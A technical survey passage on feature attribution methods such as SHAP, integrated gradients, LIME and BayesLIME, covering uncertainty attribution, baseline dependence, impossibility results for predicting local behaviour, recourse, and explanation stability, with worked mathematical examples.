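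Input stability is misleading in a different way, since sampled SHAP ranks first on it. SHAP's complexity was 2.38, close to the maximum of 2.40 for 11 features, so its scores were nearly equal. The stability metric divides each change by the original score, which favours methods whose scores are all about the same size and penalises those that give some features scores close to zero.

Rank improvement is also lopsided, since moving from fourth place to first scores 0.75 but moving from first to fourth scores −3. If the ranks of 11 features were random before and after the change, the average would be about −0.65, so SHAP's −0.50 is close to chance. On MNIST, every method scored between −0.14 and −0.44. With 784 pixels in random order, the average would be roughly −2.6, so these negative scores don't necessarily mean that the attributions are worse than chance. High scores are also inconclusive.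 With gradient × input, the diagonal score contains the square of the feature's value, so moving a feature far from zero tends to raise its score even if the members don't disagree more about its slope.

Dropconnect did better than dropout on most metrics, but Schiller and colleagues applied dropconnect only to the last layer and dropout to all the fully connected layers. The comparison therefore doesn't show which estimator is better in general. They also left out LIME and sampled SHAP on MNIST because of the computation required, so only the wine data show gradient-based methods doing better than sampling methods.

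Schiller and colleagues then asked whether different attribution methods agree on which test cases are well explained. For most metrics, the rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. For feature removal it was 0.82 on the wine data but only 0.04 on MNIST. The two measures of conveyance were almost uncorrelated. They recommend using several metrics together, which seems right, but none of the eight metrics tests whether the scores add up to the uncertainty they are supposed to explain. The diagonal scores in the two-member example would fail that test.

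### The baseline problem remains

Dividing uncertainty among the features requires a baseline, just as dividing the prediction does. The attribution of 8.95 in Depeweg's artificial problem came from a baseline of 3. If the baseline is the distribution of the training data, the average variance is 3.65 and the attribution falls to 5.35. With a baseline of zero, the mean of $x_2$, the attribution is 0, even though the outcome is noisiest there. Bley and colleagues used the training mean as the baseline when they applied integrated gradients to the variance.

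Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have the strengths and weaknesses of whatever method fills in the missing features. In a simulation where they knew the correct scores, no method was best in every case, though methods that accounted for correlations tended to do better when the features were correlated. Koenen and colleagues mention the same limitation, and Iversen and colleagues note more generally that an explanation of a variance output has the limits of the attribution method used.

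The covariance method depends on the baseline through the constant $c$, which for SHAP and integrated gradients is a member's output at the baseline. The members can disagree there even when they agree at the input. Suppose two members compute $x$ and $2 - x$. At $x = 1$ both predict 1, so the variance is zero. But with a baseline of 0, their attributions are 1 and −1, and the covariance method gives the feature a score of 1. That score comes from the members' disagreement at the baseline, where they predict 0 and 2. If the members instead compute $x + 1$ and $x + 3$, they disagree at every input, but the feature's score is always zero because their attributions are the same.

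Gradient × input and LRP have no explicit baseline, but they give a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero. In the earlier naval vessel data, the air temperature never changed, so subtracting the mean, as is usual, would make it zero in every case. Gradient × input would then give it no share of the uncertainty, although Depeweg's slopes did flag it. Bley and colleagues avoided such zeros in the electricity data by replacing each feature $x$ with four versions, $1-x$, $1+x$, $2-x$ and $2+x$, before training. Every feature can then get a score, but the constants are another arbitrary choice.

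SHAP can run a model on unrealistic mixtures of feature values, a known problem that is worse for epistemic uncertainty because ensembles tend to disagree on such inputs. Suppose a bank's model has an epistemic uncertainty of $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are this month's and last month's credit scores in standardised units. For an applicant with scores of 2 and 1, the uncertainty is 1. With the average applicant, $(0, 0)$, as the baseline, SHAP gives this month's score 2 and last month's score −1. The second value is negative because SHAP also evaluates the mixture $(2, 0)$, where the uncertainty is 4, and attributes the drop from 4 to 1 to last month's score. The two scores are so closely correlated that hardly any applicant looks like that mixture.

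The attributions don't predict the effect of small changes either. In this example, the slope of the uncertainty is 2 in this month's score and −2 in last month's, so a small increase in either score changes the uncertainty by the same amount, in opposite directions, although the attributions differ by a factor of two. SHAP is still complete and linear when it explains an uncertainty output, so the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies just as it does for a prediction.

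## Can SHAP and integrated gradients predict local behaviour?

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear attributions, which include those of SHAP and integrated gradients, can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model behaves near the input. People often assume that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, and that a feature with a score near zero doesn't matter, but neither assumption is safe in general. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from clinical trial design, where Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

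The theorem concerns end-tasks, the questions that users want an explanation to answer. In algorithmic recourse, someone affected by a decision wants to know which change to the input would lead to a better decision. In spurious-feature detection, a developer wants to know whether the model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

### The end-task as a hypothesis test

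Fix an input $x$, a feature $j$ and a radius $\delta$. The user has two candidate descriptions of what the output does as $x_j$ moves within $\delta$ of its current value. For recourse, $g^{(0)}$ might be a rising line and $g^{(1)}$ a falling one. Let $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ be the set of possible models that follow $g^{(0)}$ in this neighbourhood, and $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ the set of those that follow $g^{(1)}$. The user sees only the attributions $\phi(f)$ and applies a test $h$, which turns them into a probability of answering "falling". Bilodeau and colleagues judge the test by its worst case in each set:

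$$\text{TNR} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{TPR} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\phi(f)).$$

TNR is the true negative rate, the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising model. TPR is the true positive rate, the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling one. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "falling" with probability $q$ gets a true negative rate of $1-q$ and a true positive rate of $q$, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no test based on complete and linear attributions can do better:

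$$\text{TNR} + \text{TPR} \le 1.$$

The bound holds even if the user knows the input, the baseline and both candidates, and combines the scores however they like.

It rests on two assumptions. First, the baseline puts some probability on values of the feature outside the neighbourhood. If the baseline is the training data, a single case outside is enough. Second, the possible models include every function that matches either candidate inside the neighbourhood and continues in a straight line on each side of it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, since they can represent any function made of a few linear pieces.

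Bilodeau and colleagues restrict the theorem to continuous features, and expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values. An eligibility criterion has only two values, applied or dropped, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. But a Shapley value of zero can mislead there too. Suppose a trial has two criteria, A and B, and the result is 1 if it applies both or neither, and 0 otherwise. Starting from a trial that applies neither, adding A lowers the result by 1 if A is added before B, and raises it by 1 if A is added after B. A's Shapley value is the average of these changes, which is 0, yet dropping A from a trial that applies both changes the result from 1 to 0.

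### Why one attribution fits opposite models

The proof leaves the model alone near the input and alters it elsewhere. Take a model with one feature, an input of 0, a radius of 1 and a baseline of 3. Consider two models:

- Model A equals $x$ up to 1 and then falls with a slope of −1, reaching −1 at $x = 3$.
- Model B equals $-x$ up to 1 and then stays at −1.

Both models output 0 at the input and −1 at the baseline, so by completeness the feature's attribution is 1 in both. But raising the feature from 0 raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B. If a test returns "falling" with probability $q$ given an attribution of 1, its true negative rate is at most $1-q$ because of model A, and its true positive rate is at most $q$ because of model B.

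The same construction produces any attribution $\phi$ for any local behaviour $g$. Let the model continue beyond 1 with slope $b$, so that its output at the baseline is $g(1) + 2b$. Completeness requires $\phi = g(0) - g(1) - 2b$, and the slope that achieves this is

$$b = \frac{g(0) - g(1) - \phi}{2}.$$

The two constructed models ignore any other features. Linearity and completeness then make those features' scores zero, so both models have the same attributions for every feature. When the baseline is a distribution, changing the model outside the neighbourhood shifts its average output, which has the same effect as shifting the output at a single baseline.

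The same construction can also produce two models that are identical throughout the neighbourhood but have any two attributions we choose, so a change in a score may not reflect any change in local behaviour.

The baseline affects how extreme the altered models must be. If only 1% of the training cases lie outside the neighbourhood, the slope outside it has to be about a hundred times steeper to shift the average by the same amount. Neighbourhood SHAP gives distant cases less weight, which makes the counterexamples less plausible but does not rule them out. The theorem does not apply to VARSHAP, because VARSHAP's scores add up to a variance instead of a difference between outputs.

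### A simple class of models

The theorem concerns the worst case over a rich class of models, but the sign of an attribution can mislead in very simple classes too. Let

$$f(x) = ax^2 - x, \qquad x = 1,$$

with a baseline that is equally likely to be $\sqrt{0.75}$ or $-\sqrt{0.75}$. The baseline averages 0 and its square averages 0.75, so the average output over the baseline is $0.75a$. Completeness gives an attribution of $(a - 1) - 0.75a = 0.25a - 1$, while the slope is $2a - 1$. The two have opposite signs whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 4. If $a = 1$, for example, the attribution is −0.75 and the slope is 1. When $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 31% of the time.

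Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result for $ax^n - x$, where $n \ge 2$ is any whole number, with an error rate between 25% and 50%. Their proof requires a baseline that averages zero, a condition they omit when stating the result. The condition matters because with a single baseline of 0.8 and $n = 2$, the signs would disagree for only about 2% of draws.

The sign of the attribution is right 69% of the time, but always predicting a falling output would do equally well, because the attribution is positive only when $a$ exceeds 4, which happens in about 3 of 100,000 draws. The attribution's value, however, determines the slope exactly, since the slope is $8\phi + 7$. Anyone who knew that the model had the form $ax^2 - x$ could therefore recover its local behaviour from the attribution. The theorem doesn't apply here because the class is too small to satisfy the second assumption.

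### Tests on trained networks

Trained networks are not arbitrary members of a rich class either, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds to similar accuracy and explained the predictions for 20 test inputs. For the images, they treated each pixel as a feature and tested a sample of ten pixels.

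For recourse, the correct answer was "raise the feature" if the average output was higher in the upper half of the neighbourhood than in the lower half. The test gave this answer when the feature's score exceeded a threshold. For spurious features, the model counted as sensitive to the feature if the variance of the output over the neighbourhood was larger than in 80% of comparison cases. Here the test compared the absolute value of the score with the threshold. Repeating the tests at 40 thresholds gave a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate for each method. Guessing gives the diagonal of this plot.

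SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables. On the images, no method was clearly better than guessing. The results were similar for neighbourhoods extending from 1% to 50% of the feature's range on each side. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables can be quite simple, which makes local slopes more predictive.

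The SHAP result is weaker evidence for images than for tables, because the software estimated SHAP values by masking groups of pixels, while the test concerned single pixels. Integrated gradients with a black baseline is also limited, because it gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever its slope.

The recourse test also uses SHAP scores in a way that fails even for a linear model, where the SHAP score of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. If $w_j$ is positive, the score is negative for everyone whose value is below average. So when values are spread evenly around the average, the sign gives the right direction only about half the time. Dividing the score by $x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]$ would recover the slope $w_j$.

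This may also explain why the baseline mattered for integrated gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues found that a baseline of zeros, which was the average of the rescaled tabular data, generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum. No value lies below the minimum, so with that baseline the score in a linear model always has the same sign as the slope. The theorem still rules out a rescaling that works for every model, but the experiments probably understate what a careful user could learn about a simple model.

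Computing the SHAP scores took far more computation than finding the correct answers, which the scores failed to predict. Finding the correct answer took 20 model evaluations per feature, or about 200 for a table with ten features. The SHAP estimates for tables combined 500 samples of feature subsets with 100 reference cases, or up to 50,000 evaluations per input. Integrated gradients took much less computation, needing only 20 gradients per input to score every feature.

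### Approximations that reach as far as the baseline

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) helps explain why the local methods did better. It shows that eight common methods all approximate the model with a linear one, but use different neighbourhoods and measures of fit. SmoothGrad finds the linear model whose slopes are closest to the original model's slopes, averaged over Gaussian noise around the input. Integrated gradients does much the same along the line from a baseline of zeros to the input. KernelSHAP matches outputs instead of slopes, on inputs with some of the features switched off. SHAP and integrated gradients can therefore be accurate in their own neighbourhoods, but those neighbourhoods extend to the baseline.

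As a basic check of explanation methods, Han and colleagues propose that explaining a linear model should return its weights. They tested this on a linear regression that predicts countries' life expectancy from 20 features in World Health Organization data. Gradients and SmoothGrad returned the weights, while KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and the version of LIME with on-off switches returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Removing the final multiplication from integrated gradients would make it return the weights, but its scores would no longer satisfy completeness.

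They also trained a neural network on the same data and disturbed the features that each method had ranked as least important, which should barely change the output if the ranking is good. When they set these features to zero, SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. Whether a benchmark favours attribution methods or local methods therefore depends on whether it removes features or changes them slightly.

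Their main theorem is that no explanation fits well everywhere. Let $d$ be the largest error, over all inputs, of the best linear approximation. However well a linear explanation fits near $x$, it must have an error of at least $d$ at some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input includes this error. The theorem applies to gradients as much as to SHAP, but it does not identify where the failure occurs. For complete and linear methods, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues locates the failure in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

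### How small is small enough for a gradient?

Gradients can solve a local end-task if the changes to the feature are small enough. Suppose a user wants to tell apart two kinds of model. In one, moving feature $j$ by up to $\delta$ changes the output by more than $\delta\varepsilon$, and in the other it changes the output by at most half that. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient separates the two without error when $\delta$ is small enough, while complete and linear attributions still do no better than guessing.

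However, their proof chooses $\delta$ for one model at a time. No single radius works for all differentiable models, because a function can be flat at $x$ and rise steeply right beside it. As in the results of Günther and colleagues, what is missing is a limit on how fast the slopes change. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the Taylor bound from earlier puts the largest change in the output within $\beta\delta^2/2$ of $\delta$ times the absolute slope. Writing $s$ for the absolute slope, this means

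$$s \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\beta\delta}{2} \quad\text{(small change)}, \qquad s > \varepsilon - \frac{\beta\delta}{2} \quad\text{(large change)}.$$

When $\delta \le \varepsilon/(2\beta)$, the two ranges don't overlap, and the user can separate the models by checking whether $s$ exceeds $3\varepsilon/4$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the gradient is reliable for this task up to a radius of 0.1.

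Attributions can still be unreliable under the same limit. With $\beta = 2$, an output can rise with a slope of just over 0.4 at the input, then level off and fall back to its original value 0.6 units away. If the baseline is at that point, the attribution is zero, as it would be for a model whose output never changes.

### Evaluating the model directly

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many nearby inputs. They analyse a simple version of this test for spurious features. It draws $n$ random inputs in which each of $p$ features increases by up to $\delta$, and classifies the model as sensitive to these features if any output differs from the original. If the model doesn't use the features, its output never changes, so the true negative rate is 1.

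The true positive rate depends on how easily random inputs could miss a real effect. Suppose the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the neighbourhood, and never changes by more than $L$ times the largest change in any feature. The output must then differ from the original everywhere within $\varepsilon/L$ of that point. This region is $2\varepsilon/L$ wide in each feature, out of a total width of $\delta$, so a random input lands in it with probability $(2\varepsilon/(L\delta))^p$. The chance that at least one of $n$ inputs does so is

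$$\text{TPR} = 1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}.$$

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark that covers ten pixels. With $L = 1$, pixel changes of up to 0.05 and an output change of 0.01, the probability of detecting the effect with a single input is $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 9,500. They estimate that roughly 20,000 evaluations would give a true positive rate above 90%, but by the formula, 20,000 give 88%, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000.

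The formula also assumes that the largest change isn't at the edge of the neighbourhood. If the largest change is in a corner, with every feature raised as far as allowed, only half of the region's width in each feature lies inside the neighbourhood. The table shows how many evaluations it takes to reach a 90% true positive rate with the same $L$, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$.

| Features varied together | Largest change away from the edge | Largest change in a corner |
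|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 5 | 224 | 7,200 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 22 million |
| 20 | 209 million | 220 trillion |

This exponential growth also applies to methods other than random sampling. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the two rates add up to at most $1 + n/\lfloor L\delta/(2\varepsilon)\rfloor^p$ for any method that queries the model $n$ times, even if it also sees the gradients. With ten features and the same numbers, a perfect true negative rate and a 90% true positive rate require at least 922 evaluations.

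These are worst cases, in which the model responds only in one tiny region. If the largest changes were away from the edges, testing ten features separately would take about 50 evaluations, which is feasible for almost any model. Separate tests could miss features that matter only jointly, like the two incomes in the earlier example, either of which would cover the loan. Computing $L$ is also hard for a deep network. Without $L$, a user can still run the test and trust any effect it finds, but can't say how likely the test was to miss one.

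### When the best direction switches

Recourse has a further limit that applies to every method that gives one score per feature, including gradients. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some continuous models, no such method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if its scores point towards an input that the user can reach and that improves the outcome enough, whenever such an input exists. It is robust if its scores change continuously with the input, so that similar people get similar advice.

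The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows why. Suppose that a user can move by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving left is enough if $x \le 0.25$, and moving right is enough if $x \ge -0.25$. An explanation whose sign gives the direction to move must then be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, so it gives no direction at a point where either would have worked. SmoothGrad gives $2x$, which fails at $x = 0$.

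Integrated gradients can fail over a much wider range. For $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0, the attribution is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative on both sides of zero. To lower the output, a user should generally move $x$ away from zero, decreasing it if it is negative and increasing it if it is positive. Since the attribution has the same sign in both cases, any fixed rule for turning that sign into a direction is wrong on one side.

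Fokkema and colleagues also tested a model that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The model rejected one picture that it would have accepted with a darker background. For this picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were all zero, and following the maps from SHAP and LIME would not have changed the output.

Counterfactuals that search for the nearest acceptable input always provide recourse, so they cannot be continuous for every model. If a model accepts everything outside a circle, the advice switches abruptly from "go left" to "go right" as the input moves rightward past the centre. Fokkema and colleagues argue that useful advice should take priority over continuity, and suggest listing several options instead of one. They also prove that recourse and continuity are compatible when the acceptable inputs form a convex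 set, as they do for a linear classifier, because the nearest acceptable input then changes continuously.

This conflict is narrower than the one Bilodeau and colleagues found. It arises where the best direction switches, and a method can avoid it by letting its recommendations change discontinuously. Their impossibility theorem for complete and linear attributions applies at every input that meets its assumptions, whether or not the best direction switches nearby.

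### Was the attribution answering another question?

A defender of SHAP can reply that attribution was never meant to predict local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey say that it explains the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, and argue that scores are meaningful only relative to assumptions such as the choice of baseline. In the proof's example, the attribution of 1 is correct for both models, since each model's output is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline.

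This is a good defence of the method but not of how people use it. The applicant knows that her credit score accounts for 12 of the 15 percentage points by which her risk exceeds the average, but not how her risk would change if her score rose by ten points. The clinical-trial example shows that researchers do use attributions to draw conclusions about such changes.

Another reply is that training might seldom produce models like those in the proof, whose output rises near the input and then falls just enough to hide the rise. The experiments are evidence against this, because ordinary networks trained on ordinary data gave results close to chance. But the networks were small, and as the linear case showed, the recourse test didn't make the best use of the scores.

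A third possibility is to restrict the models. Suppose a bank's model is monotone in credit score, so that its output never changes direction as the score rises. With a single baseline, every switch in SHAP from the baseline score to the applicant's then has the same direction, as does every slope in integrated gradients. The sign of the attribution, together with whether her score is above or below the baseline, therefore shows whether the output rises or falls with credit score. It doesn't show how much her own output would change, and that change could be zero if the model has saturated.

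Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, given enough data points, but not for trees of unlimited depth. The difference comes from completeness, which means that the prediction minus the sum of the scores is the model's average output. Knowing this average rules out many shallow trees but hardly constrains deep ones. SHAP is uninformative even for sums of deep one-feature trees, where each score is exactly the feature's own effect relative to its average.

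But an attribution can be informative in this sense without predicting local behaviour. For example, two trees might each split once on a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first outputs 1 below 0.75 and −1 above it, and the second outputs −1 below 0.25 and 1 above it. Both trees output 1 at $x = 0.5$ and have an average output of 0.5, so the feature's SHAP score there is 0.5 in both. Raising the feature to 0.8 changes the first tree's output to −1 but leaves the second's at 1.

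### Predictive features instead of influential ones

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, reject the premise that an important feature is one whose change alters the output. They propose ranking features by how much knowing each value helps someone predict the model's output. Their method fits a single additive approximation for a whole dataset,

$$f(x) \approx F\Big(G + \sum_{j \in J} r_j(x_j)\Big) \quad \text{for every subset } J \text{ of the features},$$

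where $G$ is a constant and $F$ is the identity for regression or a sigmoid for classification. The function $r_j$ is learned from the data, and its value $r_j(x_j)$ is the importance of feature $j$ for this input. During fitting, random features are left out, so that the approximation has to work whichever values are known.

The method needs only recorded inputs and outputs. Rawal and colleagues point out that perturbation methods assume that the user can query the model, that the model treats artificial inputs like real ones, and that its output varies when a few features change. The last assumption often fails for a system that outputs only yes or no. These objections also apply to the repeated evaluation that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

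However, a feature can predict a model's output without influencing it. Suppose a bank's model outputs this month's standardised credit score and ignores last month's, and that the two scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.99. If the fitting procedure leaves out each feature half the time, the best approximation gives this month's score an importance of 0.68 per standard deviation and last month's 0.66. These importances are useful to an auditor who wants to know which information the decisions correlate with. But they don't show what an applicant needs to know, which is that correcting an error in last month's score would not change the output.

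Rawal and colleagues also tested explanations of a language model that predicted the outcomes of court appeals, checking whether the passages with high scores were those that human annotators had marked as important. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62. The lead over SHAP is small, and agreement with annotators measures whether an explanation looks reasonable to people. If the model had relied on irrelevant passages, an accurate explanation would have scored badly.

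## How stable are the explanations themselves?

LIME can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, show this for a defendant in the COMPAS data. The scores from 100 random samples contradicted those from 2,000, although neither the defendant nor the model had changed. An explanation can change for at least four reasons:

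- A new run of the method draws different random samples.
- The input changes slightly.
- Someone retrains the model, which produces a different function.
- Someone alters the input or the model in order to change the explanation.

Slopes and attributions can react very differently to a small change of input. When the input to the earlier function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ moves from $(1, 1.01)$ to $(1.01, 1)$, the output stays at 1, but the gradient flips from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ because only the smaller feature affects the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $(0,0)$ flips in the same way, while SHAP gives ½ to each feature at both inputs. The total local variance also stays the same if both features get equal noise, since the two inputs are mirror images. SHAP scores are averages of differences between outputs, so they can't change much faster than the output does. Slopes have no such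 limit, and neither does integrated gradients, because it is built from slopes.

Retraining can change the explanations that every method gives. Suppose a bank's data contain the same credit score twice. One trained model may use only the first copy and another only the second. The two models make identical predictions for every real applicant but have different slopes and attributions, and each explanation is correct for its own model. The covariance method of Bley and colleagues treats variation among explanations as uncertainty in the prediction.

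| Source of change | Gradient | Local variance | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random samples | No effect | Changes the estimate | No effect with a fixed baseline and fixed steps | Changes the estimate, unless computed exactly |
| Small change of input | Can jump | Small if the neighbourhood is much wider than the change | Can jump | Limited by the change in output |
| Retraining | Can be large | Can be large | Can be large | Can be large |
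| Manipulation | Through the input or the model | Mainly through the model's response to unrealistic samples | Through the input or the model | Mainly through the model's response to unrealistic samples |

### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed one measure of an explanation's accuracy and one of its stability. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of scores at $x$, and let $u$ be a random change that we subtract from the input. The two measures are

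$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\Big(\sum_j u_j\,\phi_j(x) - \big(f(x) - f(x-u)\big)\Big)^2\Big], \qquad \text{max-sensitivity} = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|.$$

Infidelity is the average squared error from using the attribution scores as slopes to predict changes in the output. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most $r$. Despite its name, it measures the stability of the explanation, not the local sensitivity of the model. Lower values are better for both measures.

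An explanation that gives every input the same scores has the best possible max-sensitivity, zero, but is useless. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$, let $u$ be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let $r = 0.1$. The gradient has an infidelity of 0.0003 and a max-sensitivity of 0.2. An explanation that always returns zero has a max-sensitivity of 0 but an infidelity of 0.0403, more than a hundred times the gradient's. The gradient changes because the slope of $x^2$ changes with $x$, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong.

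The choice of changes $u$ helps determine which method does best on infidelity, as in the tests of Han and colleagues. The gradient does well when the changes are small. If $u$ always resets every feature to its baseline value, a complete attribution gets a perfect result once we divide each feature's score by the distance that feature moved.

### Comparing only inputs with similar outputs

An explanation can fail a stability test because the model's prediction changed. An explanation of why a network predicted "airplane" should differ from an explanation of why it predicted "ship". In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels of an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%.

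They therefore compare an input $x$ only with inputs $\tilde x$ that are nearby and also have a similar logit $F_y$ for the predicted class:

$$\|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho, \qquad |F_y(\tilde x) - F_y(x)| \le \delta.$$

Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the explanations of $x$ and $\tilde x$. To find inputs like $\tilde x$, they train a generative adversarial network for each image, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The "real" images here are about 1,500 copies of the original.

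Kiourti and colleagues tested the measure on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays, using one well-trained and one badly trained network for each (99% and 69% accurate for the digits). Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, but an older version of max-sensitivity did not. On the photographs, the older version ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one.

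They are right that a stability test should allow for changes in the output, but a consistent ranking doesn't show that the new measure is correct. It uses raw distances between scores, so halving all of a method's scores would halve its apparent instability, and a method could rank first on every network because its scores are small. The outputs may also not be very similar. In their examples, $\delta$ is 5, and a fall of 5 in the logit divides the odds of the predicted class by about 150 if the other logits stay the same. Their generator loss even encourages the logit to fall by that much.

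Similar outputs don't guarantee similar behaviour either. In the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example, the outputs are identical, but the gradient has to flip to remain accurate. Stability and fidelity also conflicted in the experiments of Kiourti and colleagues, where SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity by removing sets of features and correlating the change in output with the features' total score.

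### Running the same method again

Sampling noise is the easiest kind of instability to measure, because the model and the input stay fixed. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, reran several methods on patient data with 8 features and on artificial data with 100. They measured disagreement between the feature rankings on a scale from 0 (always the same order) to 1 (no agreement). LIME's disagreement was 0.16 on the patient data and 0.57 on the artificial data, while KernelSHAP's was 0.06 and 0.99. KernelSHAP's scores on the artificial data had a standard deviation of about $3 \times 10^{45}$, which looks more like a numerical failure than sampling noise, possibly because there were too few samples for 100 features.

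A feature's score was almost uncorrelated with how much that score varied across runs (0.13 on the patient data and 0.01 on the artificial data). High scores were therefore no more precise than low ones, although an error of the same size matters less for a high score.

Madaan and colleagues tried to make LIME's scores for the important features more precise by changing how it samples. Their version finds the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to the other, and varies the features that matter there over a wider range. The standard deviation of the top feature's score fell by 16% on the patient data and 21% on the artificial data, but for the top two features together it rose slightly on the patient data. Widening the range for some features also defines a different neighbourhood, and LIME's weights depend on the neighbourhood, so the change affects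 more than precision.

LIME's ranking hardly varied for 69% of the inputs in one test on the patient data, but for only 28% on the artificial data. An average over many inputs can therefore be a poor guide to how stable one applicant's explanation is.

### BayesLIME's credible intervals

BayesLIME, which Slack and colleagues introduced, estimates sampling noise from a single run. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs at random samples, and BayesLIME treats this fit as a statistical problem with unknown weights. For a sample $z$ with switches $z'$, it assumes

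$$f(z) = \sum_j \phi_j z'_j + e, \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\, \frac{\tau^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right),$$

where $\pi_x(z)$ is LIME's weight for how close $z$ is to the input. The error $e$ covers whatever the linear model misses, and its variance is larger for distant samples. Given the samples and $\tau^2$, the scores have the distribution

$$\phi \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\phi,\, \tau^2 V\big), \qquad V = \big(Z^\top \Pi Z + I\big)^{-1}.$$

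Each row of $Z$ holds the switches of one sample, $\Pi$ is a diagonal matrix of the closeness weights, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The centre $\hat\phi$ equals LIME's own answer, so BayesLIME keeps LIME's scores and adds an interval around each. If the assumptions hold, a 95% credible interval contains the score with 95% probability. BayesSHAP does the same for KernelSHAP, using KernelSHAP's weights for $\pi_x$.

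The interval narrows as the number of samples $n$ grows. If each switch is on half the time, its variance is ¼, and the standard deviation of a score is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,n}},$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted average squared error of the linear fit and $\bar\pi$ is the average closeness weight. With $s^2 = 0.01$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$ and 100 samples, this is 0.028, so the 95% interval extends 0.055 to either side of the score. To shrink that to 0.02, we solve for $n$ and get about 770 samples, or 670 more. Slack and colleagues use this formula to predict how many more samples an explanation needs. For handwritten fours, the number ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter settings, which is a good argument against using one fixed sample size for every input.

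In the COMPAS example, the intervals from 100 samples overlapped, which correctly indicated that the top feature was unclear. With 2,000 samples, they were narrow enough to show that being female had the largest score.

Slack and colleagues tested the 95% intervals by computing them from 100 samples and counting how often they contained the score from 10,000 samples. The intervals contained it 91–97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88–98% for BayesSHAP, depending on the dataset and class. The researchers also used the uncertainty estimates to choose samples where the linear model was least certain. On photographs of French bulldogs, the error estimate then settled within a couple of hundred model runs, compared with over 1,000 for random samples.

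Their study with people is weaker evidence. They hid the pixels that each method rated most important and asked 31 people to name the digit. The participants were wrong 30.7% of the time when BayesLIME's pixels were hidden and 25.7% of the time when LIME's were. BayesLIME's pixels therefore mattered more to the participants, but the network may rely on different ones.

### What a narrow interval does not guarantee

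The "true" score in these tests is the weight of the best linear fit, which may describe the model badly. In the earlier trial with two eligibility criteria, the result is 1 if both or neither apply and 0 otherwise. If we sample all four combinations equally often, weight them equally, and fit a constant plus one weight per criterion, the best weights are both zero. With 10,000 samples, the 95% intervals extend only 0.02 to either side of zero, although each criterion can change the result.

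BayesLIME also reports the size of the error $e$, which can reveal the problem when the intervals around the scores do not. With more samples, the intervals shrink toward zero, but the error settles at whatever the linear model cannot capture. In the trial example, the error's standard deviation stays at ½, which is as large as the spread of the results.

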